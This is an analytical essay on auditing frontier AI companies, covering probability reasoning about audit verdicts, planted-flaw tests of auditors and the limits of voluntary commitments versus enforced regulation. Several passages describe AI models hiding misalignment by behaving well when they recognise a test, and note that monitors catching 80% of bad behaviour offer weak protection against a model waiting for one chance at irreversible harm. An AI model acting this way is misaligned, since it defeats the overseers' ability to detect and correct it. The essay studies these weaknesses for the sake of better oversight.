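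The hardest case for the formula is the October 2026 review in which Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, but were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. If they would have given that verdict for 90% of safe models and 75% of dangerous ones, it should raise an observer's confidence that the models are safe from 50% to only about 55%. If their methods couldn't detect the danger at all, the verdict shouldn't change anyone's confidence.

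Other parts of the review are more useful. Jurkovic and colleagues based their verdict mainly on the models' limited abilities, which other researchers can test, although METR's trouble with Mythos 5 shows that such tests can become inadequate. Their criticism of Anthropic's monitoring doesn't depend on being able to detect hidden misalignment. They are also more credible as auditors because they admit the limits of their methods, though this doesn't make Anthropic any safer.

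Better access for auditors, which METR now has, would solve only part of the problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the company's files may contain no sign of the danger.

Researchers can measure how much an auditor misses by planting problems. One team would train some models to have a hidden dangerous tendency, and another would try to identify them. If the auditors caught 18 of the 20 altered models, that would suggest an unsafe model has about a 10% chance of passing. This estimate would be too low if the planted problems were easier to find than natural ones.

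METR's Frontier Risk Report found that monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner. If a real model misbehaved ten times, with an independent 80% chance of detection each time, the monitor would almost certainly catch it at least once. But each attempt would still have a 20% chance of going unnoticed. Such monitoring is therefore good evidence about a model that is often reckless, but much weaker evidence about one that waits for a single chance to do irreversible harm.

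### Whether voluntary checks could be enough

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that strong private audits could give even sceptics "justified confidence" in AI companies. They note that companies in many industries already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The argument is convincing for claims that an auditor can recheck, such as whether a safeguard resists a known attack. Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when the rules changed, but a court had made those audits compulsory and a regulator could punish the factories.

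For now, private audits could justify trust in parts of a company's safety work but not all of it. They are less convincing as evidence that the company's models won't cause a catastrophe, because no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by the company.

Gyges objects that METR's authority over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. Competition makes this problem worse. For example, a company that cared only about money would break a promise to delay if keeping it would cost $500 million in sales and breaking it would cost $200 million in lost reputation.

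Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" by showing its rivals how to build AI responsibly. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this argument. But the strategy gives a company reason to make sacrifices only while it can stay at the frontier. That reason may disappear when a pause would let a rival overtake the company, which could be when a pause matters most.

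A law helps only if it changes the company's decision. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would still leave the company in the example $299 million better off if it broke its promise. A regulator with the power to block the release would remove that option. The objection therefore supports only laws with strong enforcement powers.

Voluntary agreements can survive competition. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* compares them to arms control agreements, some of which countries have kept without any higher authority to enforce them. Arms control agreements are more likely to succeed when few countries need to take part, the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, and each side can check on the others. Only a few companies lead in AI, but they lack clear lines and good ways to check on each other. Some treaties also collapsed as more countries acquired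 the technology, and the same could happen as more companies reach the frontier. Cotra expects that companies will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and between countries.

Conversely, people may demand near-certainty and lose useful systems as a result. Avin and colleagues count "foregone benefits" among the harms of a general loss of trust in AI. Raising an observer's confidence from 50% to 99.9%, a standard no AI company could meet today, would take more than three clean audits as strict as the one in the first example, all with independent errors.

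How much certainty to demand depends on the stakes. A release is worthwhile if the odds that it is safe exceed the harm of an unsafe release divided by the benefit of a safe one. If the harm and benefit are about equal, as they might be for a translation tool, even the lenient audit's odds of 1.58 to 1 are enough. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the strict audit's 9.5 to 1 is barely enough. If it is a million times the benefit, the odds from any current audit are far too low. The worry about demanding near-certainty is sound for ordinary products but not for models that might cause a catastrophe. A company can sometimes reduce the possible harm, for instance by releasing a model to a few vetted customers first.

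The company and the public may still disagree about how likely a model must be to be safe before it is released. Suppose a safe release is worth $1 billion to each of them, while an accident would cost the company $1 billion and the public $9 billion. The company would gain on average from releasing the model if the chance of safety were above 50%, but the public would want at least 90%. Even a company that is honest about its evidence has a reason to set the required chance too low, so someone else should set it.
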